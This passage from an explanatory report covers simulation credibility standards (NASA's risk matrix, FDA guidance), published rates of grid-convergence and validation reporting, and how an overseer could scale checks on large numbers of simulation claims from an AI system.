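| Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Simulations in red boxes are clear candidates for meeting the whole standard. For those in yellow boxes, the project's management and an independent technical authority decide together whether to follow it. For those in green boxes, there is no particular requirement to follow it.

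Suppose the pump on the bracket could severely injure someone if it fell, which counts as a significant consequence. If the simulation is the only evidence that the bracket will hold, its influence is controlling and the box is red. Some load tests on the real bracket would reduce the simulation's influence to minor and turn the box yellow, and ample tests would turn it green. An engineer can therefore gain confidence through better numerical checks or a physical test, whichever costs less.

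The standard also grades the evidence for verification from 0 to 4. Level 1 requires informal checks of some features. Level 2 requires documented checks of all features, with most of the important errors within their limits. Level 4 requires reliable practices that cover the whole model, with every error meeting its requirement. NASA advises against combining this grade with the grades for other factors, so good agreement with measurements can't make up for missing verification.

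The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which builds on V&V 40. Companies first state the question the simulation should help answer, then rate the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. The combined risk determines how demanding each check should be. In a January 2024 webinar on the guidance, the FDA used the number of validation test samples as an example, with options ranging from a single sample to a statistically relevant number. A medium risk could justify the middle option.

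The FDA recommends some evidence about the code, the numerical error and agreement with reality, but sets no general threshold for any of them. It also encourages companies to submit their plan, with an argument for why the evidence will be enough, before they do the work. Submitting the plan early is close to a discretization commitment, and it lets the FDA object while the plan is still easy to change.

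These documents only partly address AI. The FDA guidance covers models based on physical principles and excludes purely data-driven ones. An ordinary stress analysis set up by an AI system therefore appears to fall within its scope, but a neural operator trained only on data does not. NASA (2026) addresses AI more explicitly in the current handbook to its standard. It distinguishes AI that serves as the model, AI that supplies inputs and AI that automates part of the work, and wants engineers to assess how each use affects credibility. It recommends approaching AI-generated models with a scope and intent similar to those for all other models, but warns that the model or its training data may be impossible to examine.

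### How well do people comply?

Such rules apply to only some people who run simulations. NASA's standard is mandatory only where a programme, project or office directive cites it. *Is Your Mesh Refined Enough?*, a paper on the grid convergence index, says that solid mechanics has neglected discretization error, whereas many fluid dynamics journals require an estimate of it.

Reviews of published medical research suggest that many authors leave such checks out. *Computational Analysis of the Pulmonary Arteries in Congenital Heart Disease* examined 34 papers on blood flow. Sixteen reported testing whether the result depended on the grid, and 12 of those gave their criteria. Three other papers took their cell size from a test on a different geometry. Some authors may have run a test without reporting it, but an overseer can't tell from the paper.

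Validation was no better in the 17 studies of broken collarbones reviewed in *Finite element modeling of clavicle fracture fixations*. Eight addressed validation, and only two of those made their own measurements. *CFD*, an undated survey of computational simulation, found that 22% of newly published models came with tests that others could use to verify them.

Reported tests also vary widely in strength. *Biomechanical comparison of different bilateral percutaneous vertebroplasty*, a study of spinal fractures, accepted a 3.0 mm grid because the peak stress changed by less than 5% when the grid was refined to 2.5 mm. The refinement ratio was only 1.2, so a change just below 5% would imply an error on the 3.0 mm grid of about 16% for a second-order method and about 30% for a first-order one. The study also ran a 2.0 mm grid but reported only whether each change was above or below 5%, so readers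 can't compute the observed order.

By contrast, *Evaluation of the Haemodynamic Behaviour of Stenosed Aortic Heart Valves* computed a grid convergence index for two quantities in six heart-valve models. The largest value was 1.85%, below a stated limit of 4%. It also reported the safety factor and the range of refinement ratios, which makes the result easier to judge.

None of this evidence shows how well authors comply when an editor enforces a rule, and the medical studies may not represent other fields. But the evidence suggests that if an AI system is trained on published simulations, many of its examples will lack an adequate grid study.

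### What changes when claims come in large numbers

Claims from AI systems also need more checking when errors would have more serious consequences, but rating each claim separately can understate the risk. If 20 of 200 claims are wrong, a finer run has a 10% chance of preventing the $500 loss from the part's failure. That chance is worth $50, less than the run's $80 cost, so a finer run isn't justified for any claim judged on its own.

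If one fault in the AI system causes all 20 errors, however, it costs $10,000 every week until someone finds it. Ten audits cost $800 and have a 66% chance of exposing the fault in the first week. They are worth the money, provided the overseer traces the error to its cause and doesn't just reject the claim that revealed it. An overseer should therefore rate the consequences of a fault in the system as well as those of each wrong claim.

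Under NASA's rules, credible results from another model can lower a simulation's influence from controlling to significant. For a moderate consequence, this changes its box in the matrix from red to yellow. If the same AI system produced both models, they may share a mistake, and the second adds much less support than the lower rating implies.

NASA and the FDA both rely on case-by-case discussion, which would soon overwhelm the experts at 200 claims a week. The overseer would have to set the rules for each class of claim in advance and discuss only the exceptions. Some checks take less work per claim as the number of claims grows, because one code verification can serve thousands of runs that use the same options.

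The journals' practice of requiring authors to produce the error estimate also scales well. If the AI system has to submit the coarser runs with every claim, the overseer can repeat the coarsest run using about 0.4 core-hours per claim. Doing this for all 200 claims takes 78 core-hours a week, less than the computing used to produce a single claim.
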